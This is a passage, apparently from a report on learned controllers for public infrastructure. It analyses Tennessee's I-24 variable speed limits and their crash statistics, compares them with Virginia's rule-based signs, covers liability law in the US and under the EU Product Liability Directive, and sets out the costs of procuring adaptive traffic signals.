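| Westbound, gantries with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% |
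| Eastbound, gantries with a 70 mph maximum | 97.6% | 86.5% |
| Westbound, all gantries | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Eastbound, all gantries | 87.4% | 84.4% |

The all-day figures for all gantries are lower mostly because the policy picks 70 on a clear road and the program lowers it to the local maximum, which is harmless. The peak-hour figures are a better measure of the policy, because almost any controller would pick 70 on an empty road at night. In the eastbound afternoon peak, the guards changed more than one choice in eight even on the 70 mph gantries, mostly through speed matching.

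The step-down mask acts before the policy chooses, so it doesn't count as an override. The 98% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask.

The figure shows that the guards leave most of the control to the policy, but not that the policy's choices were good. A controller that displayed 50 mph on every gantry, day and night, would score 100% on the ordinary road, because it would never pick 30 or 70, exceed a permanent maximum or create a bounce. The figure could also be useful for monitoring, because a sudden rise in overrides would suggest a broken sensor or a change in traffic.

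### The direct comparison with the old rules

The best evidence for the learned controller comes from seven westbound gantries over 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, on a stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. The controller set the speed limits shown on the signs, while the latest version of the rule-based algorithm calculated its own limits from the same radar data without displaying them.

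Under the test's strict standard, whenever a vehicle's speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 as the vehicle passed. The learned controller did this 88.6% of the time and the old rules 74.4%, so the "14%" improvement is in percentage points. Missed warnings fell by more than half, from 25.6% to 11.4%. False warnings stayed about the same, at 1.6% and 1.7%, which suggests the improvement didn't come just from showing 30 more readily.

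Shadow running can't show how drivers would react to a sign, but that weakness matters less here because the test only checks whether the sign matched the traffic just ahead.

The learned controller gave correct warnings 98.0% of the time when judged by the radar data it used as input, but 88.6% of the time when judged by camera data. When the engineers used camera data as the input, the camera-judged score rose to 94.0%. Better sensors could therefore add more than 5 points without any change to the policy.

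The team also marked 546 unexpected slowdowns by hand in the first half of 2024. The old rules took an average of 2.15 minutes to respond, and the learned controller took about half a minute, a 75% reduction. At the traffic flow used in training, about 200 vehicles would pass in the time saved. Some of this gain may be possible without learning. Traffic-centre staff told the state's evaluators that the new software had cut the activation threshold from 3 minutes to 30 seconds. Engineers can also shorten a threshold in hand-written rules, though they may get more false warnings.

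The traffic centre logged these events more than nine minutes after they began. Some of its staff now check the nearest camera when the speed limits drop unexpectedly.

### Which changes in crashes could be chance

It is much harder to tell whether the better warnings prevented crashes. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the signs went live with the year after, counting the system as active whenever it showed a limit below the maximum. Monthly crashes with the system active fell 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8, while those with it inactive rose 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The total barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month.

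The paper's abstract reports a 26% cut in the crash rate, apparently by adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. The proper comparison divides one ratio by the other and gives 24%. That would be the right measure only if, without the signs, the crash rate when the system was active would have changed in the same proportion as the rate when it was inactive.

The learned policy set the speed limits for less than a third of that year, but the title of the US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes the 14% to the AI system.

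If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the difference between two counts *a* and *b* has a standard error of about √(*a* + *b*). Crashes with the system active fell from about 221 to 190 a year. The standard error is √411, or about 20, so the fall of 31 is about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2 for judging a change too large for chance.

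| Crashes compared | Before | After | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System active, one year | 221 | 190 | 1.5 |
| System inactive, one year | 283 | 318 | 1.4 |
| Both together, one year | 504 | 508 | 0.1 |
| Secondary crashes, Zhang and colleagues | 86 | 43 | 3.8 |
| Secondary crashes, Gu and Han | 97 | 78 | 1.4 |
| Fatal crashes, yearly rate | 9 | 8 | 0.2 |
| June to September 2023, first signs | 448 | 369 | 2.8 |
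| September 2023 to February 2024, new software with rules | 827 | 822 | 0.1 |
| March to December 2024, learned policy | 1,528 | 1,283 | 4.6 |

The last three rows come from Castro and Barbour, who compared each stage with the average for the same months in earlier years.

The fall in fatal crashes from 9 to 8 is not evidence that the road became safer. If the true rate had stayed at 9 a year, there would still have been a 46% chance of 8 or fewer in any given year.

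The difference between the 14% fall and the 12% rise is about 2.1 standard errors, which is slightly stronger evidence than either change alone. But it depends on knowing when the signs would have been active before they existed, which the team estimated by running old radar data through the algorithm. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, a University of Tennessee evaluation for the state, found the old radar data too limited to represent traffic before the launch. Marking too many of those earlier hours as active would produce the same pattern of a fall, a rise and an unchanged total.

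Zhang and colleagues report that secondary crashes, which happen in the queue or disruption after an earlier crash, halved in the first year. Gu and Han, comparing almost the same two years, report a fall of only 20%. Gu and Han's count then went back up to 96 in the year to June 2025, the first full year under the learned policy. The halving therefore probably depends heavily on how Zhang's team identified secondary crashes.

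### Whether the learned policy reduced crashes

Crashes fell by 18% in the first summer, with the signs on and no learned policy, by 1% under the new software's rules, and by 16% under the learned policy. The 16% fall is too large for chance, but learning may not have caused it, since something else produced a fall at least as large in the first summer.

Gu and Han's yearly totals don't show the improvement either. There were 1,503 crashes in the year to June 2024, mostly under hand-written rules, and 1,543 in the next year under the learned policy. The two reports cover somewhat different stretches and use different, incomplete records. Over about five months, the cameras detected far more crashes than the official databases contained, and the database that Castro and Barbour used for their safety figures had only 45% of them. A modest change in the share of crashes recorded could look like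 a safety gain or hide a real one.

Gu and Han's most convincing safety result is for rear-end crashes, the type that queue warnings should prevent. Using other motorways around Nashville, they predicted that 1,314 would have happened without the signs. The actual number was 1,130, or 14% fewer. The 18.1% fall in serious-injury crashes rests on about five crashes and could easily be chance. A federal summary of their work, the US Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026), mistakenly gives 18.1% as the fall in all crashes.

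These estimates compare having signs with not having them. Gu and Han deliberately left aside which algorithm was choosing the limits.

### Why one report finds $4.98 and the other $1.13

Castro and Barbour put the benefits at 4.98 times the costs, while Gu and Han found a return of $1.13 per dollar for largely the same project.

| | Castro and Barbour | Gu and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | $74.5 million | $59.8 million |
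| Period | 15 years | 10 years |
| Discount rate | 3.1% | 7% |
| Yearly saving from crashes | $29.8 million | $10.7 million |
| Fatal crashes | Included | Left out |
| Savings from less delay | $1.6 million a year | None |

The period and the discount rate explain only a small part of the gap. Combining Gu and Han's $10.7 million a year with the state's costs, period and discount rate gives a ratio of about 1.6. Most of the remaining gap comes from the value of the crashes avoided.

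Fatal crashes strongly affect the state's estimate because its report values each death avoided at $13.2 million. One fewer death a year would account for 44% of the report's yearly crash saving, yet the change in fatal crashes is well within chance. Gu and Han left fatal crashes out for lack of evidence, and their own count of them rose from 6 to 7. Their $1.13 is therefore cautious, while the state's 4.98 could change greatly after one year with more deaths.

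From March to December 2024, when the learned policy was running, the total cost of crashes was 14% higher than in the same months of earlier years, although there were fewer crashes, according to the state's report. Castro and Barbour mainly blame an increase in serious injuries. But three more serious-injury crashes, at one injury each, would account for less than $4 million of the $32 million increase, so most of it must have another cause.

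Both ratios include gantries, sensors and other equipment that hand-written rules would also need, so neither measures the return on the learned controller itself. The decision-support software cost $5.8 million, about 8% of the state's total, and the learned policy is only one part of that software.

### Longer westbound journeys

The system hasn't made journeys faster. Castro and Barbour found that the average westbound trip took 7% longer in the learned policy's first ten months, at 23.5 minutes. Gu and Han looked only at peak hours and found a larger increase for westbound trips, from an average of 27.9 minutes in the two years before the signs to 31.9 in the two years after. Morning congestion also started about 20 minutes earlier and in places lasted an hour longer.

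More traffic is probably one reason. The distance driven westbound rose by about 6% according to Gu and Han's daily figures, though their report gives 10.3%. Journey times were also rising before the signs were introduced, by more than three minutes in the final year. They fell by about a minute in the first full year of the learned policy, which might reflect the policy, drivers getting used to the signs, or something else.

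Earlier warnings may account for some of the extra time, since lower limits slow down the drivers who obey them. Many drivers don't obey them, and Gu and Han found that compliance was lowest among morning drivers heading for Nashville, especially in the fast lane. The US Department of Transportation's *Deploy system-wide data integration and conduct a data quality assessment to support* (2026) repeats their advice to enforce the limits during congestion, because drivers may otherwise get used to ignoring them.

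### Virginia's signs without a learned policy

Virginia is a useful comparison because its signs work similarly but no part of their algorithm is learned. The signs cover 15 miles of Interstate 95 northbound near Fredericksburg and went live in June 2022. *Operational and Safety Effects of the I–95 Variable Speed Limit System* (Cho, Robartes and Fontaine, 2025) describes the algorithm, which compares speed, occupancy and variation in traffic volume with fixed thresholds. It can lower the limit before or after traffic breaks down. As in Tennessee, the limit can fall by at most 10 mph from one pair of signs to the next. Engineers tuned the thresholds in a simulator, then adjusted three of them by hand after eight months.

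| First year with signs | Interstate 24, Tennessee | Interstate 95, Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Rules for over eight months, then the learned policy | Rules |
| All crashes | +1% | −2% |
| All crashes on nearby roads | +9% and +19% | +14% to +23% |
| Journey times | Little change eastbound, longer westbound | Shorter on Sundays, much longer on Fridays |

In both states, crashes stayed level on the roads with the signs while increasing on nearby roads. That is what one would expect if most of the benefit came from the signs, whichever algorithm sets them. But the two roads can't be compared precisely, because Interstate 24 has daily commuter queues, while the worst queues on the Virginia stretch come from weekend and holiday traffic.

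Virginia's results have the same statistical weakness. Fatal and injury crashes fell from 67 to 58, a drop of only 0.8 standard errors. The estimated crash saving of $4.9 million a year, or $2.6 million after subtracting the cost of longer journeys, comes entirely from that drop. The US Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports 22% fewer fatal and injury crashes over the first eight months, but the drop over the full year was 13%.

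### A trial that would isolate the learning

Tennessee didn't want to switch the signs off for a proper trial, because drivers would have lost any benefits the signs provided. But it could have kept the signs on and alternated the learned policy and the old rules week by week, since both algorithms already ran on the same live data.

With about 1,500 crashes a year on the corridor, an alternating trial would need about two years to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in crashes, and more than eight years for a 5% difference. If the state had started one in March 2024, it could have detected a 10% difference by the spring of 2026.

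Without such a trial, the case for the learned policy is that it gives better and earlier warnings, which a road authority that already has signs and sensors could reasonably want. An authority with neither should expect most of the safety benefit to come from the signs, and could start with hand-written rules, as Tennessee did.

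## Settling who is liable when the controller errs

After an accident that involves a learned controller, an injured person may be able to sue the controller's owner, its supplier or the firm that installed it. Three areas of law mostly decide who pays:

- Under negligence law, a person or organisation pays for harm that it caused by taking too little care.
- Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product. In the EU it pays even if it was careful.
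- Public-body immunity blocks some claims against governments, mainly those about policy decisions that courts think officials should make.

### How a published standard protects an engineer

To win a negligence case, the injured person normally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in that position, and so caused the harm. Courts compare an engineer with other competent engineers, and a published standard makes that comparison easy. An engineer who timed a yellow light with the usual formula can show the court the formula, and an expert can confirm that other engineers use it.

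This protection isn't complete, because a court can find a whole industry careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tug companies didn't supply radios.

An engineer who uses a learned policy has no such formula to cite and few peers who have done the same. They have to defend the choice with their own tests, and the opposing side's expert can challenge each one.

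A learned policy can leave a city facing more claims that are hard to defend, even if it is safer on average. Suppose a city's junctions have ten injury crashes a year under standard timings and eight under a learned policy. Five of the old crashes no longer happen, but three new ones do, each after an unusually short green. The city could have answered all ten of the old claims by showing that it followed the standard. Now the three people hurt in the new crashes can argue that the city's departure from normal practice injured them. The five people who avoided a crash don't know it, so they never appear in court.

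The city could cite the overall drop in crashes, from ten to eight, as evidence that its choice was reasonable, but a drop that small could easily be due to chance.

### Immunity for signal timing in the United States

American states have given up much of their immunity from lawsuits, but most still protect "discretionary" decisions. State courts disagree about whether the timing of a traffic signal counts as discretionary.

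In Buffalo in 1955, two cars collided and one of them crushed a pedestrian against a fire hydrant. A jury blamed the city for leaving only four seconds between one road's green and the other's. The New York Court of Appeals overturned the verdict four to three in *Weiss v. Fote* (1960). It held that a city is liable for such a plan only if it adopted the plan without adequate study or without a reasonable basis. Buffalo had studied the traffic, and the signals had changed about 1.5 million times in three years without a known accident. That record is still compatible with an average of about one accident a year, by the formula for failure-free hours. The city also had to keep reviewing the plan in use, so later accidents or changes at the site could have ended this protection.

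The Supreme Court of Iowa, in *Graber v. City of Ankeny* (2003), took a stricter view. A driver who went through a red light said it had changed too quickly for her to stop. Immunity depended on whether the city had a choice about the timing, and whether that choice involved weighing social, economic or political priorities. The city did have a choice, but the court treated its reasons as ordinary safety engineering and refused immunity. The ruling allowed a trial to go ahead without deciding whether the city was liable. The court acknowledged that most states where the question had come up had granted immunity.

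In *Zank v. Larson* (1996), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the city of St Paul was immune from liability for the timing of a traffic signal because it had balanced two dangers. An expert calculated that the junction, a complicated one, needed more than five seconds of all-red, when every direction is stopped, for vehicles to clear it. The city had given it one second. If the all-red is too short, vehicles may still be in the junction when cross traffic gets a green light. If it is too long, drivers may think the signal is stuck and go.

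Under New York's rule, the owner of a learned controller would rely mainly on records from before launch, such as simulations, shadow running and a signed approval. The rule poorly fits a controller that keeps learning in service, because nobody has studied it in its current form. In Iowa, a city council vote on the reward might help the owner. A reward that counts a minute of waiting on foot as two minutes in a car sets a priority between groups of people, which is closer to a public policy decision than setting the length of a yellow light.

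Some states have statutes that protect authorities from liability for approved designs. In California, an authority can be immune if an authorised official approved the design beforehand and there was substantial evidence that a reasonable official could have approved it. It is unclear whether approving a learned policy would count as approving every green time the policy later sets.

### When a program makes the choice

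The closest comparison is an Arizona case. Phoenix used a program called SIGWAR to help decide which junctions should get signals. A 13-year-old cyclist died at a junction without one, and his parents sued. Marder's *Kohl v. City of Phoenix* explains that the Arizona Supreme Court treated the lack of a signal as a direct result of the city's decision about how to choose junctions, which was immune from liability. The junction had never ranked high enough for closer study, and according to Osborn Maledon's *Kohl v. City of Phoenix* (2007), nobody claimed an operational mistake had kept it off the list.

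By analogy, a city that formally adopts a learned policy might be immune from liability for the timings the policy produces, but not for leaving a broken detector connected. The analogy could fail if judges think officials didn't understand the policy they were adopting.

The plaintiff in the Iowa case argued that the city's engineer had simply fed data into a computer and used the timings it produced. The Supreme Court of Iowa said nothing showed the city had relied on those timings alone. In closed-loop operation, a city does rely on the program for each green light, so it would have to argue that people used their judgement earlier, when they chose the reward, the limits and the tests.

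The national manual on traffic-control devices also affects liability. Where it uses "shall", a city must comply, and a breach can cost the city its immunity and usually counts as evidence of negligence. Where it uses "should", engineers may depart from it, but they need a good reason, and an injured person can still cite the departure. The Iowa court read the provisions on signal timing as guidelines, as most courts have. A fixed safety layer that enforces every "shall" therefore has legal as well as practical value. If a driver crashed after a 15 mph drop like the one in the Interstate 24 roadworks example, their lawyer could cite the manual's 10 mph limit, however good the system's average record was.

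In Colorado, people can sue a city for failing to repair a traffic signal that shows conflicting directions, which is close to the fault a conflict monitor is meant to detect. Colorado Politics' *Colorado Springs not liable for collision resulting from inoperative traffic light* (2024) reports that an appeals court refused to extend this rule to a signal that worked in one direction and was dark in the other. The rule would almost certainly not cover poor green times from a learned policy either.

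### Outages and reliability penalties

In the United States, a power company's tariff (the rates and conditions its regulator approves) often excludes liability for outages unless the company was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately. After the 1977 New York blackout, a grocery chain won damages from Consolidated Edison because a jury found gross negligence. But in 1985 the state's highest court rejected a claim by a tenant who fell on dark stairs in a shared part of his building, because his landlord held the electricity contract for that area.

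If a well-tested learned controller made a mistake and caused a blackout, most customers would therefore struggle to recover their losses. A company that ignored its own engineers' warnings about the controller would be more likely to be held liable. Tariff limits on liability also protect a company much less when faulty equipment starts a fire or injures someone who isn't a customer.

Penalties under NERC's reliability standards may worry a utility more, because nobody has to prove gross negligence. In 2005 Congress set the maximum at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have raised it above $1.5 million. Most penalties are far smaller, but Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout that began after an engineer disabled protective relays while diagnosing a faulty switch.

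The company registered with NERC remains responsible for compliance, even if a vendor's software chose the action. The company can ask the vendor to reimburse it for any penalty, but it can't transfer that responsibility.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new rules, in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. They make several changes that matter for learned controllers:

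- Software is a product, whether it runs in a cabinet or in the cloud, and its developer is a manufacturer.
- In judging whether a product is defective, courts consider its ability to keep learning after sale.
- Once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence in a form that people can understand.
- The court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned.
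- The manufacturer remains liable for faulty updates, and for failing to supply necessary safety updates, while it controls the software.

A further presumption, which could matter most for neural networks, applies when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The injured person then only has to show that a defect is likely. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. It adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. A supplier therefore can't avoid liability by saying that nobody could have predicted what the policy would do. It can still rebut a presumption, for example by replaying the decision and showing that the policy behaved safely.

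The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover lost time or a business's lost profits, so a learned traffic controller that only causes jams creates no claim under it. Electricity counts as a product, and in 2014, under the old rules, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held a local grid company liable without fault for a voltage surge that damaged household appliances. A grid company could face the same kind of claim if a learned voltage controller caused a surge.

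A city can become a manufacturer too if it develops a controller for its own use, or substantially modifies someone else's without the supplier's consent. Retraining the policy on local data might count as a substantial modification. Retraining can also bring an older controller under the new law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the law may apply to older products that are substantially modified or updated after its start date.

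Each member state must write the directive into national law, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Where a country is late, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

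National versions will also differ a little. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland doesn't allow that defence. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to use the presumption about complexity.

The directive does not make negligence claims any easier against a city that merely uses a controller. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that Europe needs less regulation.

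### What insurers have excluded

American insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many of them use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, all limited to generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers a trained system able to create "content or responses", such as text, images or code.

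An insurer could argue that a green time is a "response". That argument seems weak for a small network that outputs two numbers, and American courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer. The argument would be much stronger for a language model like the one that controls ten junctions in China.

Broader exclusions are harder to dispute. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the insurer Berkley's exclusion for any use or development of AI. It applies to policies that protect directors, trustees and professionals. A consulting engineer who installs a learned controller could therefore lose cover for professional mistakes, even if the city's general policy still pays.

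Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt these exclusions, and no leading court case has interpreted them. Most policies don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). That can favour the policyholder, but it makes a dispute more likely after an accident. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions could cause confusion, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

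### A queue on a level crossing

In an invented case, a city in an EU country that has adopted the directive runs a learned controller at a junction 100 metres beyond a level crossing. The single lane between them holds about 13 cars. The controller may set any green light between 8 and 40 seconds. The signals are not linked to the crossing, because the old timings never produced a long queue there, and no rule requires a link.

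One evening the policy favours the main road and gives the lane from the crossing only 10 seconds of green in each 90-second cycle. About five cars leave in that time, but seven arrive in each cycle. The queue just before each green grows by two cars each cycle, from 7 to 15. The fourteenth car is standing on the track when a train hits it and injures the driver. A green of 14 seconds would have kept the queue at seven.

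| Defendant | The driver's argument | The best defence |
|---|---|---|
| City | It knew about the crossing and set no limit on the queue | It reasonably relied on specialists |
| Supplier | The policy ignored an obvious danger | The integrator gave it the wrong site data |
| Integrator | It sold the whole system under its own name, or set unsafe limits | It only installed the supplier's product |

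The claim against the city is for negligence under national law. The other two claims can rely on the directive, and the controller's compliance with every rule is a weak defence against them. A manufacturer escapes liability if the law required the feature that made its product defective, but the rules here allowed a 10-second green without requiring it. The defence that scientific knowledge could not have revealed the danger would also fail, because engineers have known about it for decades. In 1995 a train at Fox River Grove, Illinois, hit a school bus that was waiting at a red light with its rear over the track, and seven students died.

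If the supplier and the integrator are both liable, the driver can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then divide it between themselves. A mistake by the city doesn't reduce what they owe the driver, but the driver's own fault in stopping on the track might. The railway company can't use the directive to claim for its damaged train and would have to sue for negligence.

A contract can't take away the driver's rights under the directive. It can decide how the city and the two firms share the bill, mainly through the terms on:

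- who lists the dangers around the junction and turns them into limits;
- who approves a new version of the policy or a change to the limits;
- who pays for claims and legal costs, and up to what amount;
- what insurance each firm must carry, and which AI exclusions are unacceptable;
- who keeps the logs, for how long, and who may read them.

To work out what went wrong, the city needs logs of the detector readings, the policy version, the green time the controller requested, the green time the signal gave, the limits in force and who last changed them. It also needs any queue alarms and the railway's record of the train and barriers, kept on the same clock as the city's logs.

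If the detectors reported 15 cars and the policy still output 10 seconds, the evidence points to the supplier. If the detector near the track had been broken for three weeks, the evidence points to whoever maintained it. If the integrator had entered the distance as 200 metres, the supplier can argue that its component was configured incorrectly.

Missing logs would hurt the manufacturers most. A court can presume that a product was defective if the law required it to record its operation and it was unable to, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep such records. The driver has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, and the right to compensation normally ends after ten years. Keeping one record per cycle for ten years would produce about 3.5 million entries per junction, which would cost very little to store.

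In New York, the same case against the city would depend heavily on whether the city's pre-launch study had considered the crossing. In Iowa, the city would probably have to defend its timings at trial.

### Whether liability keeps learned controllers out

There is little direct evidence that fear of liability keeps learned controllers out of public infrastructure. No published survey seems to have asked road authorities or grid companies whether they abandoned a learned controller for fear of being sued, and no reported lawsuit seems to concern one. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Source References* lists an old lesson from intelligent transport projects, to set up a working group on liability among the public partners. That suggests liability needed attention, but it doesn't show that liability stopped any project.

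Insurance Journal cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher that found nearly eleven times as many AI lawsuits in 2025 as in 2021. But most AI litigation so far has been about matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors, so the increase is weak evidence about liability for infrastructure controllers. The lack of lawsuits over infrastructure also proves little, because so few learned controllers are running, and an owner who was too afraid to install one would not be sued over it.

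Liability looks more like a reason to keep a learned controller within tight limits than a main reason to reject it, because these controllers are uncommon even where the risk of liability is low. Most American states that have ruled on signal timing protect their cities from lawsuits over it, yet learned signal control is rare there. Tariffs shield many utilities from outage claims, but learned tools for the grid mostly give advice. A bad temperature setting in an ordinary building seldom hurts anyone, and most buildings still run on schedules. The comparison is rough because managers may fear lawsuits that they would easily win.

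Some people think indemnities and insurance already solve the problem. Cities have bought adaptive signals from outside firms for decades, and a supplier can promise to cover a city's losses from a learned controller in the same way. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) argues that existing policies may cover some AI losses, and Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that specialist AI policies have appeared.

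An indemnity from the supplier protects a city well if the supplier is large and has ordinary insurance, but less well if it is a start-up. If a court orders the city to pay €5 million, the supplier's indemnity stops at €1 million and the city's own policy excludes AI, the city pays the remaining €4 million itself. Insurers may also charge too much or refuse cover because they have almost no accident records for learned controllers. Before signing, a city can check whether it is covered by describing the controller to its insurer and asking for written confirmation.

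## Buying the controller and keeping it running

A city that likes the results of a trial still has to buy the controller. Its staff must write a business case and a specification, run a tender, connect the winning product to old equipment, maintain it and eventually replace it. Adaptive signals that don't use learning went through this process first, so their history helps distinguish problems specific to learned controllers from problems that arise when a public body buys anything new.

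### How far adaptive signals have spread

Fewer than 1% of American traffic signals had adaptive control in early 2013, according to the Federal Highway Administration's web page *Adaptive Signal Control*. The agency was promoting the technology at the time and promised average travel-time gains of more than 10%. SCATS, an adaptive system, had been on sale in the United States since 1992.

The latest federal survey counts agencies instead of signals. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* reports that in 2023, 36% of state highway districts with signals and 21% of local agencies with signals used adaptive control at one or more junctions. Most of those districts, and about half of those local agencies, used it at less than a quarter of their junctions. If every agency had the same number of signals, between 2% and 12% of signals would have adaptive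 control. Its use has grown over a decade, but it still covers only a small minority of signals, even though it doesn't need a neural network.

Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Signal Control*, asked agencies what discouraged them from adopting adaptive signals. Their 2015 survey covered 212 people who choose signal equipment, plus some agencies that already had adaptive signals.

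| Problem | Agencies that knew of adaptive control but hadn't bought it | Agencies that had bought it |
|---|---|---|
| Too expensive | 43% | 25% |
| No funding at present | 41% | Not asked |
| No expertise at present | 33% | Not asked |
| Benefits not demonstrated | 32% | 22% |
| Too much extra detection or communications equipment | 23% | 32% |
| Too complicated for staff | 9% | 17% |

Before buying, agencies worried mostly about money. Afterwards, they complained most often about the detectors, and nearly twice as many agencies found the system too complicated as had expected to. Even so, two thirds of the buyers were satisfied.

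### The business case in Manchester

The best public figures for a learned signal controller come from a student's master's thesis. Avtan, in *Smart Transportation and Signalisation in Manchester*, interviewed two officials at Transport for Greater Manchester about VivaCity's controller. One put the cost of equipping a single busy junction at about £60,000, including 11 sensors, repairs to the poles that hold them and software in the roadside cabinet. Maintenance adds £500 per sensor a year. Over ten years that makes

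£60,000 + 10 × 11 × £500 = £115,000

or about £102,000 after discounting.

The official's biggest difficulty was matching short-term funding to benefits that arrive slowly, are spread across the whole network, and are hard to measure. Drivers each save a few seconds and the air may get slightly cleaner, but the transport authority receives no money from either. Funders may also see the controller as experimental and ask for long pilots first. The other official added that the region's transport money is split among ten councils with different priorities.

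National grants paid for the Manchester trials. Such a grant covers sensors and engineers for a year or two. The £5,500 a year for maintenance continues long after the grant ends and has to come out of an ordinary budget.

### Ten years of retiming for comparison

The obvious alternative is to pay an engineer to retime the junction every few years. Greeley, Colorado, reports spending $283,000 to retime 63 junctions, or about $4,500 each, and plans to repeat the work about every five years (City of Greeley, *Citywide Traffic Signal Retiming Saves Time and Money for Greeley Drivers*, 2025). Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Signal Operation and Management* gives a similar price of $3,500 to $4,000 for 20 to 30 hours of staff time. Florida Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signal Components* gives a range of $1,000 to $8,000 every three to five years.

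The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Capital Cost of an AI-Driven Adaptive Signal Control* (2026) describes a pilot in Maricopa County, Arizona. The vendor estimated a cost of $115,810 per junction, plus $10,050 a year to run it. It is unclear from the summary whether the rule that picks the timings was produced by training, so this may not be a learned controller.

| Option for one junction | First cost | Yearly cost | Ten years, undiscounted |
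|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, Manchester | £60,000 | £5,500 | £115,000 |
| "AI-driven" control, Maricopa County | $115,810 | $10,050 | $216,310 |
| Retiming every five years at Greeley's price | $4,500 | None | $9,000 |
| Retiming every three years at Greeley's price | $4,500 | None | $18,000 |
| Retiming every three years at Florida's top price | $8,000 | None | $32,000 |

At $1.30 to the pound, the Manchester controller costs about $150,000, or 8 to 17 times as much as retiming at Greeley's price. This comparison somewhat overstates the controller's extra cost, because its price includes new sensors. Video detection for a whole junction costs $16,000 on Florida's list, and a city whose wire loops have failed would have to spend roughly that much anyway. But neither controller's price includes the city's own staff or any retraining after the road layout changes.

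Grants can widen the gap. The federal government paid 90% of Greeley's bill, so the city itself spent about $450 per junction.

Retiming doesn't reliably help either. MetroPlan Orlando, a regional planning body in Florida, spent $1.0 million in 2024 on retiming 20 corridors and four separate junctions, and calculated a benefit-cost ratio of −0.4. The ratio was 16.4 in 2023 and −16.9 in 2022. It counts only travel time along the corridors, so a plan that gave more green to side streets or pedestrians would score badly even if that was the intention. The large swings also suggest that traffic growth and other changes between the before and after measurements affect the ratio as much as the retiming does.

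### Do the savings repay quickly?

Vendors argue that the price hardly matters because the savings are so large. *Automating the Signal Retiming Lifecycle*, by the traffic technology vendor Miovision, adds that manual retiming takes months of data collection and leaves agencies with backlogs and outdated timings.

Avtan's calculation seems to support the vendors. It gives £13.99 of benefit for every pound spent, and at the first year's rate the benefits would cover the installation in under five months. The calculation takes 40% of about 35,000 vehicles a day, on 250 working days a year, and multiplies by 11 seconds saved per vehicle. That comes to about 10,800 hours a year, valued at £15 to £18 an hour.

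The traffic assumptions are fairly cautious, but the 11-second saving comes from VivaCity's own measurements at one junction in Salford. The project breaks even at a saving of 0.8 seconds per vehicle. In Cambridge, VivaCity reported a 1% improvement over a recalibrated system. A 1% saving on a 55-second journey would return about 70p per pound spent. The thesis also compares the controller with leaving the junction alone. If retiming could have saved 10 of the 11 seconds, the controller's extra second would be worth about £129,000 over ten years, barely more than its cost.

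The Maricopa estimate is less well supported because it extrapolates from one week at one junction to a year at 170 junctions. Equipping all 170 at the vendor's price would cost nearly $20 million, plus $1.7 million a year.

Still, the vendors are right that even a small real gain would justify the system at a busy junction. The Maricopa system costs about $20,700 a year more than retiming at Greeley's price. Greeley values drivers' time at roughly $25 an hour, so at a junction with 30,000 vehicles a day, saving each driver 0.3 seconds would justify the difference. But no trial of affordable length could detect a saving that small. The savings would also go to drivers while the city pays for the system, so a project that is worth doing for the public can still be hard for a transport department to afford.

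### Specification and tender

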